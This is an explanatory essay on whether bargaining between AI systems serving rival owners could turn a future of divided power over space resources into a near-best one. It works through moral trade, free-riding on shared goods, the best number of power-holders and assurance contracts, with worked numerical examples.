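# Can AI bargaining make a future under divided control efficient?

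## The argument that bargaining can repair the losses of divided control

Advanced AI may lead to divided control, in which many governments, companies and private groups with different values each hold a lasting share of power and resources, and each has AI systems that can plan, build and defend on its behalf. Under concentrated control, one person or small group decides how nearly all resources are used. Rivals who share power have often fought, raced to arm themselves and neglected common problems, and the same failings could do far more damage once the resources of space are at stake. Some philosophers and policy researchers think AI could also remedy these failings by making deals between the parties easy to reach and hard to break. Their proposal relies on the large assumption that each AI does what its owner wants, which leaves the question of what the owners can achieve together.

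Suppose four groups have each claimed twenty-five of a hundred galaxies. The homesteaders want a humane society, a good version of today's, in and around the Milky Way. The utilitarians want as many happy lives as matter and energy will support, and don't mind where. The conservationists want galaxies left as they are. The monument-builders want shrines to their founder. Luck decided the early claims, and the utilitarians got the Milky Way.

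If each group does as it likes with its own quarter, the utilitarians get about a quarter of the value they believe the hundred galaxies could yield. This falls far short of what they would consider a near-best future, which is one that achieves most of the achievable value. The same problem arises for many other moral views. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No easy eutopia* that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that few possible futures come close to the best one.

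Agreement on values would solve the problem, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, they imagine two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism. The two can still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and then each would think the other's ideal future misses most of the possible value. The hope therefore rests on deals between people who still disagree.

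### Four ways to lose value

Conflict and racing waste resources or direct them to ends nobody chose. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have picked. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so farming societies grew larger and won the fights over territory. Nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Among the galaxies, a group that uses part of its wealth for homes or shrines expands more slowly than one that uses everything to copy itself and claim more territory. Given enough time and no agreement to stop them, the copiers will own everything, which none of the four groups wanted.

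Missed trades also waste value, though less visibly. The homesteaders hold twenty-five galaxies they hardly care about but not the Milky Way, which they love. The utilitarians would happily trade it for two distant galaxies. If nobody proposes the swap, or each side fears that the other will take its galaxies and then renege, both keep galaxies that the other values more.

Divided control can also leave shared goals unfunded. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives poverty reduction in distant countries and an end to factory farming as examples. All four groups might want Earth's species and cultures preserved permanently. Each still does better for itself by spending on its own project and letting the others pay for preservation, even though all four would prefer that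 everyone paid.

The last loss comes from executed threats. A threat is a conditional commitment to do something the other side dislikes, made to obtain a concession. Suppose the monument-builders, who care nothing about animals, promise to fill five galaxies with animals in pain unless the utilitarians hand over ten. If the utilitarians refuse and the monument-builders keep their word, those five galaxies will be worse than empty. Unlike a missed trade, which only forgoes a gain, an executed threat can make the future as a whole worse than nothing.

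These losses are part of what many writers now call astronomical waste. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in a 2003 paper, where it meant only the loss from delaying expansion into space. As the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry explains, later authors usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion. The entry also roughly estimates the loss from delay. The universe is about ten billion years old, and nothing suggests that its usable resources are running down much faster than that age implies, so a year's delay loses perhaps one part in ten billion of what is attainable. At that rate, using the galaxies one percent worse than necessary loses as much as waiting a hundred million years, while a thousand years of negotiation loses one ten-millionth. Parties who care about the total therefore have good reason to negotiate for a long time before they build anything, provided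 that nobody uses the talks to race ahead and that they do not much mind waiting.

### What counts as a gain

How much a deal can achieve depends on how the parties value additional resources. If a party's preferences are linear, twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, so the utilitarians value fifty galaxies exactly twice as much as twenty-five. If a party's preferences are saturating, extra resources matter less and less, and eventually hardly at all. For example, twenty-five distant galaxies might give the homesteaders 60 percent of everything they want, when ten would have given them 59 percent. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes an extreme case, a person who is content if their own "neck of the woods" is as they like it and the rest of the future avoids what they find repugnant.

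Groups with saturating preferences can be satisfied with few resources, while two groups with linear preferences may compete for every galaxy, so it matters which kind will hold the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the decision-makers of a world with advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Ordinary appetites saturate long before that, so most spending would go to whichever desires saturate most slowly. The wish to help others saturates slowly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that selfish wishes can be linear too. Someone can want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Today's billionaires also give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. They hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5 percent return would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away around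 $50 billion.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, by each party's own values. If the homesteaders give the utilitarians twenty distant galaxies in exchange for the Milky Way, the utilitarians go from twenty-five galaxies to forty-four. The homesteaders go down to six, but one of those is their home, so they now have perhaps 95 percent of what they want. Both groups are better off, so the swap is a Pareto improvement between the two of them.

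The conservationists may object to the swap, because the homesteaders would have left those twenty galaxies empty and the utilitarians will fill them. If the conservationists care mainly about a few especially beautiful galaxies, a clause that spares those will settle the matter. If they value every untouched galaxy equally, the utilitarians would have to leave all twenty alone. They would then have twenty-four galaxies to settle instead of the twenty-five they had before, so they would have no reason to make the swap. Deals between parties with moral views tend to have third parties who care about the result, because a moral view usually extends to what other people do with their own property.

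The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no deal. In the example so far, failed talks mean that everyone keeps what they have. If failure instead meant a war that would leave the utilitarians with twelve galaxies, they should accept a deal that leaves them fifteen, even though this is much worse than the peace they started with. The guarantee that everyone gains is therefore weaker than it sounds unless it specifies what the gains are measured against.

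The same difficulty arises between neighbours. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier asks whether bargaining over noise should start from a right to make it or a right to quiet. Deals are possible either way, but the choice determines who ends up richer. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, wants existing law to supply the starting point and democratic politics to amend it. However, no law yet supplies a starting point for bargaining over the galaxies.

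### The argument in five premises

With those terms in place, the case for AI bargaining runs as follows.

1. Parties with different values could gain greatly from deals with one another.
2. What blocks such deals today is transaction cost (the effort of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them), hidden information and weak commitment.
3. AI removes these blocks.
4. AI does not strengthen threats enough to cancel the gains.
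5. The deals serve everyone who matters morally, and people can correct them later.

If all five premises hold, divided control can lead to a near-best future by many moral views at once. The first three alone support only the weaker conclusion that the parties will make all available Pareto improvements. The resulting outcome could still be terrible for beings who had no part in the bargaining, or one party could have extorted most of what the others owned. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to rule out these possibilities.

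The later sections test these premises. For the first, they cover trade between moral views and the funding of shared goods; for the second and third, negotiation costs, private information, checkable promises and programs that read one another's code; for the fourth, incompatible demands, threats and the proposed defences against them; and for the fifth, beings without bargaining power and agreements that nobody can undo.

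An example from Assadi is useful because Premise 2 can look too convenient, as if only friction prevented a settlement. Two states agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources in that proportion and avoid fighting. But the first state will be stronger once it holds 60 percent, and nothing stops it from making new demands. The deal can fail even if both sides are rational and well informed, because neither can commit to keeping it.

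The argument also assumes, though the list omits this, that at least some of the bargainers want the right things. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a small minority might be enough, perhaps as few as one person in a million, if those people hold the correct moral view, will spend most of their resources on it and can trade. If none of the bargainers hold that view, trade just gives everyone more of what they mistakenly want.

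### Where the main writers stand

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a near-best future is partial moral agreement combined with trade. They expect superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any human, to make contracts iron-clad and search for deals that people would miss. They are also the writers most alarmed by threats, which they think could make a future of many bargaining groups worse than extinction, though they say they have not studied threats closely. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1 percent of what it could be. He moved close to 10 percent after encountering some of these arguments and then settled at 5 to 10 percent, so even an advocate of trade expects at least nine-tenths of the potential value to be lost.

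Krier is more optimistic and focuses more on the near future. He imagines everyone having a personal AI agent that negotiates over traffic, noise and building plans at almost no cost, so that people could settle by agreement much of what regulators now decide. He would still have the state enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic acts, such as causing a pandemic, that nobody can sensibly put a price on. Both roles require an enforcer with authority over the parties, which rival powers spread across galaxies may not have.

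Assadi doubts that coordination between AI systems will be anywhere near perfect. In the optimistic case, AIs show one another their code to prove they will keep a promise, but he replies that the inner workings of a neural network may be no easier to understand or deliberately alter than those of a human brain. He does not predict failure, but he thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that future technology will favour transparency over deception. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), by researchers publishing through Google DeepMind, has since raised a different worry about premise 3. It argues that developers train powerful systems to solve problems alone in an unchanging world, whereas releasing such systems changes the world they must act in. An AI that serves its owner faithfully could still be bad at reaching agreement with other people's AIs.

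Seth, a writer on the forum LessWrong, rejects divided control as a starting point. He argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that concentrated control may be the least bad option. In his view, past rulers did most of their harm out of greed, fear of overthrow or ignorance, and a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would suffer from none of these. Such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and he thinks centuries of security and honest advice would improve most people's values. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, with a 1 to 10 percent risk of a horrible one. He considers divided control worse because many actors would control AI that can invent weapons and better AI. Safety would require defence to beat attack in every domain at once, or surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would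 hold concentrated power anyway.

Seth's opponents in the companion debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey* (2026), doubt his psychological argument. One commenter thinks comfort breeds complacency and asks what would become of a three-year-old whose every order an AI obeyed. Seth calls his estimates uncertain and agrees that it would be better to build neither kind of world. MacAskill and Moorhouse add an objection that applies even if the rulers are kind: the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the correct moral view, and nobody outside the group has anything to trade. Even a benevolent ruler could therefore produce a pleasant future that falls well short of near-best. Seth's point about weapons is harder to answer. It makes premise 3 much more demanding, since the parties would have to reach and enforce an agreement on dangerous technology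 before any of their other deals could matter.

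## How much parties with different values can gain by trading

When the homesteaders give up twenty distant galaxies for the Milky Way, each side gives up something it values less and gets something it values more. Ordinary trade works the same way and need not involve anyone's ethics, but people can also trade over what they think is right. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering that modern farming causes. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty abroad, but he eats meat because he finds it a little more convenient and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor, up from about $100 a year, and that Paul will give up meat. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the world's poorest people is well worth the inconvenience. Victoria would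 never have given that much to fight poverty for its own sake, but the agreement roughly doubles what she does for animals.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, both may think the swap makes the world better, but it is ordinary trade. They are swapping because their charities need different things, and the deal would work just as well if they agreed on every moral question. Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat would count as moral trade, but Ord calls it a mixed moral trade because only Victoria is acting for moral reasons.

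Moral trade can work even between opponents, as long as they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. The trade can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then see the two gifts together as worth a net $500 to their own cause, and should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side's campaigners.

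Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, defines moral trade differently. In Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft from 2025, a trade is moral only if each party cares how the other behaves. By this test, a Jewish and a Christian colleague who cover each other's shifts on their holy days are making an ordinary trade, because neither minds what the other does on a Saturday. The same swap looks like a moral trade by Ord's definition, since he counts duties that bind only the person who holds them. The distinction matters when parties share the galaxies, because a conservationist who thinks only that she herself must leave nature alone doesn't need the others to do the same, while one who thinks everybody must do so wants something from every other party. Pelc also notes that a person who trades blueberries for raspberries should be glad that tastes differ, whereas Victoria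 would much rather Paul agreed with her about animals than trade with him.

Few people have tried such trades. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, thousands of people used websites to exchange votes. For example, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state would vote for Ralph Nader while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to cancel Republican donations against Democratic ones and send the money to charity, but it went offline before anyone had traded, apparently over unresolved questions of election law. Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans on similar deals before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to them, even on abortion, but those with the strongest views were the least willing, and people worried most about whether the other side would keep its word. I expect real deals to be rarer than these survey answers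 suggest.

 

Moral trade raises a problem that ordinary trade doesn't, because Victoria has to believe that Paul wasn't going to give up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and he thinks contract law can do little to supply it. Moral trade can also create bad incentives. Someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop, and the monument-builders might announce plans to use a beautiful spiral galaxy just so that the conservationists buy them out. Ord expects the gains from moral trade to be large, but doubts that they will match those of ordinary trade.

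*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) had already made a case for compromise on a larger scale. It imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the AI that will settle the future. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and the welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove the 60 percent of suffering wildlife that the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of every kind. If each side considers this 60 percent as good as victory, both get a certain 60 instead of an expected 50.

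### What is left to trade after a technological boom

Some of today's reasons for trading may disappear. Investors often trade because they disagree about what a company will be worth, and they would disagree less if all of them had superintelligent advisers. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay, four other differences survive:

- Kind of resource. Some groups may want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their star, while others want to preserve beautiful regions.
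- Location. The homesteaders care about the Milky Way in particular, and the utilitarians don't.
- Timing. People who want to benefit those now alive need resources soon, while a patient group can wait a billion years.
- Risk. Even a very advanced civilisation may be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious group could sell its claim to a bolder one.

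In all these deals the parties divide resources more sensibly, and each then uses its own share. They can sometimes do better by using the same resources together. Two value systems are resource-compatible if the same resources can nearly satisfy both. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and a group that cares mostly about wisdom. Left alone, each might build a society that the other thinks is nearly worthless. They could instead build one whose members are both very blissful and very wise. That society would be a hybrid good, meaning a single use of resources that does well by two standards.

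Parties with similar views can gain less from trading than parties with different ones. Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob will each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other, even though they have much less in common with her. Pelc sees something like this in polarised politics. Once views on religion, diet, climate and vaccines all divide along party lines, it is hard to find anything that one side wants and the other can easily give up.

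At the opposite extreme, Pelc describes a population in which each person has one pet issue and is indifferent to everyone else's. Without transaction costs, each person could win everyone's cooperation on their issue, and they would all be as well off as people who agreed about everything. This works because a person who gives up meat to please one neighbour can still give up proprietary software to please another. It works less well when people want the same resources, since a galaxy filled with shrines can't be used for anything else.

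### Why linear preferences limit the gains

Suppose two parties with linear preferences each control half of all resources. If they don't trade, each gets 50 percent of the value it would get from controlling everything. A deal could at most double this to 100 percent for each, and only if a single use of resources were perfect by both parties' standards. If they put everything into a hybrid that is 60 percent as good per galaxy as each party's ideal, each gets 60 percent, a gain of one-fifth. If the hybrid is less than half as good as each ideal, they do better apart.

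Swaps have the same limit. Tomasik describes one faction that needs stars to power simulations of happy minds and another that needs planets for the iron and carbon to make steel paperclips. Suppose each faction gets 90 percent of its value from the resource it favours and 10 percent from the other. If each starts with half the stars and half the planets, each gets 50 percent of the value it would get from having everything. If they trade until one has all the stars and the other has all the planets, each gets 90 percent. This is a large gain, but still less than double.

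With a hundred equal parties, each begins with 1 percent, so a hundredfold gain is possible in principle. But it would take one good that almost fully satisfied a hundred different value systems at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even two linear views will rarely have much of a hybrid if each wants something very specific, and a hundred seems hopeless. (Goods that everyone values a little are more promising, and the next section deals with them.)

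Trade can multiply what a party gets by at most one divided by its share of the resources. A group with a thousandth of the resources could therefore gain a thousandfold, provided that the others hardly mind giving it what it wants. For example, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds and improving it takes few resources, the minority who do care can trade for a great deal of improvement. These gains are relative to a peaceful division. If the alternative is a war that would destroy half the galaxies, a settlement also saves those galaxies, whatever the parties' preferences.

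Some parties might not want to divide resources at all. Tomasik considers an agent that wants one giant happy brain and believes that its value grows with the square of its size. Half the matter would give it only a quarter of the value, so it prefers a 50 percent chance of everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare and that compromise doesn't benefit them. The second claim seems too pessimistic, because Ord suggests tossing a coin for projects that people can't split. Two evenly matched agents of this kind would have the same odds with a coin toss as in a war, and the winner would get an undamaged universe. They would still need a way to make the loser accept the result.

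### How many power-holders are best

Trade can achieve far more if most people's preferences saturate. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) shows this with a model of three types of power-holder, which its author credits to MacAskill. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings, which the model assumes is the correct aim. "Rivals" also have linear preferences, but for something incompatible, such as untouched space or endless copies of themselves. "Easygoers" have saturating preferences. They may want a pleasant human society in the Milky Way, and they don't care much about what happens elsewhere.

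Now suppose that someone auctions off space. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, while everything further out stays cheap. If the bodhisattvas and rivals are equally rich on average, they divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(R+B) of its possible value, which is two-thirds for two bodhisattvas and one rival. The number of easygoers doesn't affect this fraction.

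Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A group of a hundred power-holders will probably contain neither, and then nobody does anything worthwhile with the distant galaxies. Each additional power-holder is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough to contain several of each type, the expected value levels off at one half, and adding members only makes the outcome less variable. If both types were a hundred times rarer, the expected value would still level off at one half, but the group would have to be a hundred times larger.

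Some power-holders may be worse than rivals. The author adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero, for instance by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. Some might want this for its own sake, and others might cause it by threatening it (a separate section covers threats). The author's "wild guess" is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. The table uses one in 100,000 for destroyers and keeps one in 10,000 each for bodhisattvas and rivals.

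| Power-holders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | close to 0% |

With these rates, the best number of power-holders is about 15,000. Across the author's whole range of guesses, adding power-holders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm after that. The author thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, because the others would see the danger and might, for instance, refuse to let a suspected destroyer leave the solar system without a verifiable promise. The author therefore gives this part of the model less weight in the final estimate.

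That estimate is 10,000 to 1,000,000 power-holders. A bodhisattva needs a strong commitment to doing good with most of their resources, a sound way of reflecting on values, and the right initial moral intuitions. Multiplying rough ranges for how common each trait is gives between one person in four and one in a million. If rivals are about as rare, the gains from adding power-holders continue until there are between 100,000 and a million of them. Adding power-holders also helps because large groups can more easily fund goods that everyone values a little, and because people reflect better when equals argue with them. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, but ten to a hundred independent power-holders would probably fix most of that problem.

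Forethought attaches many caveats to these numbers. They are based on the assumption that power-holders differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living people do, whereas coup members would probably be colleagues with similar backgrounds. They are also based on the assumption that the correct moral view is linear, and they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. Taking all this into account, the author's best guess is that the ideal number of power-holders is higher than the models suggest.

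The assumption that matters most, I think, is that rivals are rare.

The number of power-holders affects only how reliably the future reaches its plateau. The height of the plateau depends on what share of people with linear preferences want the right thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in a thousand is an altruist, then altruists make up about one in a hundred of the people with linear preferences of any kind, which implies that about a tenth of all people have linear preferences. If bodhisattvas are still one in 10,000 people but everyone else in that tenth is a rival, the expected value falls from 50% to 0.1%, however many people hold power. The auction produces a good future only if the easygoers stay easygoing once they are enormously rich.

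### Whether abundance makes agreement easier

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that great wealth will make people less inclined to fight over shares. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, he coined "Paretotopia" for outcomes in which every party gains enormously. He assumes that the value of resources to a party grows with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same, and compares a world whose resources grow by 50% with one whose resources grow a thousandfold.

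Suppose two parties each hold half of today's resources, and each scores one point for every tenfold increase in its holdings. If total resources grow a thousandfold and the parties split them equally, each scores 3. If one party instead grabs 90 percent, it scores 3.26, and the other still scores 2.3 because its holdings have grown two hundredfold. The grab raises the first party's score by less than a tenth. If a failed grab would leave that party where it began, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 92 percent. If total resources grow by only half, an equal split scores 0.18 and a successful grab scores 0.43, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41 percent. Success would also leave the other party much poorer than it began.

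The result is different for parties that value resources linearly. After a thousandfold expansion, half is worth 500 and nine-tenths is worth 900, so trying to grab nine-tenths is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 56 percent. The threshold is the same for a millionfold expansion. Drexler's argument therefore works for homesteaders but hardly at all for utilitarians or monument-builders.

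Drexler mentions further limits in his 2024 restatement, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (AI Prospects). People who want to be richer than their neighbours can't all have what they want, though a poor person in a very rich world might mind the gap less. He considers the desire for power over others a harder problem. He also assumes that the parties can make themselves secure even if some have far more than others.

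In *Growth and Civil War* (2023), which Assadi quotes, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that prosperity gives a potential robber more to take but also makes each extra dollar matter less to him. With logarithmic preferences the two effects cancel exactly. If everyone's wealth doubles, a tenth of a neighbour's fortune is twice as many dollars, but each dollar matters half as much. So wealth makes robbery less attractive only if the value of an extra dollar falls faster than that, or if robbers also risk losing what they already have. Garfinkel concludes from the empirical evidence that it does fall fast enough. Assadi replies that this is a fact about human psychology today, and that it may not hold for whoever makes the decisions later.

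According to *To conquer or compel*, economic development makes states better able to project power but less willing to fight over certain issues, and rich states less often go to war to conquer tangible things. This gives some support to Drexler's hope, since galaxies are tangible. But a moral party may mainly want to change what others do with their own property, and wealth might not make it less eager to do so.

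Less encouragingly, today's billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as weak evidence that more wealth won't make people much more generous. The figure is hard to interpret, because some billionaires may intend to give later, and others may keep their money for the control it brings. If many of them simply like owning things, they would be rival bidders in the auction for distant galaxies.

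### Why the date of the bargain matters

Economists often model a negotiation with John Nash's rule that the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the result can depend heavily on when the parties apply the rule. Many people have some wants that saturate quickly and other, much weaker wants that never do.

Suppose the homesteaders value a safe and prosperous home at 900 points and each galaxy beyond it at 1 point. The utilitarians value every galaxy at 1 point, and a hundred galaxies are available besides the home. If the two groups bargain today, while the homesteaders' home is still at risk, a deal that gives the homesteaders only the home gains them 900 points and the utilitarians 100, for a product of 90,000. Giving the homesteaders ten galaxies as well would lower the product to 910 times 90, or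 81,900. So a bargain that maximizes the product gives the utilitarians all hundred galaxies, and the homesteaders get 90 percent of the points they could possibly get.

Suppose instead that the two sides wait to bargain until the homesteaders are rich and will have their home whether or not the talks succeed. The home is then part of the disagreement point, so only extra galaxies count as gains, and the product of the two sides' gains is largest when each takes fifty. The utilitarians get half of what an earlier deal would have given them, while the homesteaders go from 90 percent of what they want to 95 percent.

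An early bargain therefore looks much better for anyone with linear preferences, and the others lose little by it. But the homesteaders can work this out too. If they expect the boom to give them a home anyway, they would lose almost nothing if talks failed, so they will bargain as if they were already rich. The utilitarians can get favorable terms only while the homesteaders are in doubt about getting a home. Tomasik compares such deals to insurance, since someone who wants only to survive should gladly give up a small chance of owning the universe to be nearly certain of staying alive.

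Drexler's argument depends on timing in the same way. AI Prospects has a footnote about a person who lives on $100,000 a year. For most people, doubling that income would matter far more than going from $100 million to $200 million, although a logarithmic utility function assigns the two steps equal value. He concedes that his argument needs the parties to face something like a single decision about the whole expansion before the boom. If they first grow a thousandfold and then argue over shares, each already has its 500 units, and they are competing over a fixed total, just as they would have been at the start. A long series of small decisions could lead them there without anyone having chosen it.

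Distance is another reason to settle early. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, is about 110 million light-years across. Tomasik calculates that delegates sent by radio from its edge would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and their decisions would take as long to get back. Checking whether the inhabitants of a distant galaxy had kept their promises would be even harder, since they could destroy the inspectors. Within the Milky Way, a round of talks would take only about 100,000 years. Tomasik thinks space would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave, either by giving each faction its own region or by sending out probes that carry an agreed mixture of everyone's values. That would work only if the probes' descendants kept those values for billions of years while they went on learning, and he doubts that they would.

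## Shared goals and the free-rider problem

A hundred parties can hardly share one hybrid good, but they can gain a great deal if they all care a little about the same moral public good, even if their other values differ widely. Such goods are harder to fund than most public goods because nobody can charge people for the fact that poverty has ended, whereas a lighthouse keeper can collect fees from ships that enter the harbour.

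Forethought credits the term to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who illustrated it in 2020 with a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he values a dollar given to a peasant at one cent and gives nothing. If the king takes a dollar from every noble, each loses one dollar, but the peasants receive a thousand, which each noble values at ten dollars. The nobles would all vote for this tax, and for increases until they had given up 45 percent of their income, when the two classes would have equal total incomes.

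The economist Milton Friedman described this idea in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), before it had its current name. He wrote that he benefits when poverty is relieved, whoever pays for it, and that people might all be willing to give "provided everyone else did". He thought public pressure could get everyone to give in a small community but not in a large, impersonal one. Forethought points out that Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who had overlooked the problem.

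### How large the gains can be

In an example from Forethought, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", its term for whatever best satisfies the values they share (perhaps civilisations of happy people). Everyone values both goods linearly, but values their own simulations a thousand times as much as consensium and other people's simulations not at all. If each acts alone, they all build simulations and get one unit of value each. If they all switch to consensium, each gets a thousandth of a unit from each of the million galaxies, or 1,000 units in total, whereas two parties with linear values can at most double their value.

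The deal breaks even at a thousand people. Someone who cared half as much about consensium would still gain five-hundredfold, so beyond a certain number of participants, how altruistic each one is hardly matters compared with what they agree on. If they all favoured punishing wrongdoers excessively, coordination would make the future worse than private indulgence would have.

In a second example, which adds ordinary needs, ten billion people share $100 trillion. Each person's satisfaction is √x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g, where x is their spending on their own basics, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's combined spending on consensium.

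| Who decides | Basics | Simulations of oneself | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler with everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Basics bring diminishing returns, and after the first $400, another dollar does more good if spent on simulations. A ruler therefore buys $400 of basics and spends the rest on simulations for himself. Ten billion uncoordinated people with $10,000 each do the same on a smaller scale. But if they act together, when each person contributes a dollar, ten billion dollars go into consensium, a shared good. This adds 0.05 to each person's satisfaction, twice what a dollar of simulations would add. Each person then buys only $100 of basics and puts the rest into consensium, which raises their score from 260 to 505.

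Coordination works in this example only because so many people take part. Each person values a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium, so four billion coordinated people would still buy no consensium. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. The 10,000 to 1,000,000 power-holders that came out best in the previous section would be enough for the lower ratios but far too few for the highest.

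### Why a contract that nobody can break still fails

Even if the third premise holds and AI removes every obstacle listed in the second, one galaxy-owner can keep her simulations while the other 999,999 people switch. She then gets 1,000.999 units instead of 1,000. The extra 0.999 units are about what she would have had with no deal. Perfect enforcement can't prevent this, because she never signs the deal and so breaks no promise.

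An assurance contract binds its signers to pay only if enough others sign too, which is meant to make signing attractive. Forethought models one for 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on consensium at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and $900 goes to consensium; otherwise nobody pays. For simplicity, the model treats any money above $900 as wasted. Everyone values the $900 of consensium at $9, so if the contract passes, signers gain $8 and non-signers gain $9.

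A situation in which all 1,000 sign is unstable, because any one of them could withdraw and save a dollar. The model therefore looks for a probability of signing that leaves each person indifferent. Let X be the number of other people who sign, a binomial variable with 999 trials. (Forethought's appendix prints 899, evidently a slip.) A signature decides the outcome only if X is exactly 899, and it then gains the signer $8. If X is 900 or more, the contract would have passed anyway and the signature costs $1. The two balance when

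8 × Pr(X = 899) = Pr(X ≥ 900).

This happens when each person has about an 89.5 percent chance of signing, and the contract then passes about 33 percent of the time. People get about $2.70 each on average from a scheme that could have given each of them $8.

Larger populations do better or worse depending on how the benefit of success compares with the random variation in the number of signers. This variation grows with the square root of the population. For 100 million people and a 90 percent threshold it is about 3,000 people. If everyone values consensium at 0.1 percent of private spending, success is worth $90,000 to each of them, and the contract passes 99 percent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 percent, success is worth $900 for a payment of $1, which is still a wonderful bargain, but the contract passes only about once in a thousand tries. (Forethought gives 0.001 percent for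 this case, but its own equation yields about 0.1 percent.)

The same equation applies to Forethought's other examples. The million galaxy-owners would pass their contract about four times in five, which is better than the general pessimism suggests. The ten billion people in the table would almost never pass theirs, because each would get back only $1.80 per dollar if it passed.

Requiring every signature would remove the temptation to free-ride, since everyone would know that the deal fails without them. But one careless or stubborn person could then block it. If 1,000 people each have an independent 99.9 percent chance of signing, all of them sign only 37 percent of the time. A million such people would essentially never all sign.

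An AI mediator could instead name exactly 900 of the 1,000 people and tell each of them that the deal depends on them. None would then want to withdraw. This fits Nishimura and Shinohara (2006), who report that voluntary participation has efficient equilibria when a public good is all-or-nothing, but that full participation can fail when the good can be provided in any amount. However, everyone would prefer to be among the hundred left out, and if the mediator would replace anyone who refuses, people no longer have a reason to accept.

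### Bonuses, matching funds and an impossibility result

Alexander Tabarrok's *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) proposed funding public goods with contracts that pay signers a bonus if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a person asked to pay $80 towards a good that is worth $100 to him. He gains $20 by signing if everyone else signs and collects a bonus if they don't, so signing is better whatever the others do. The essay also reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

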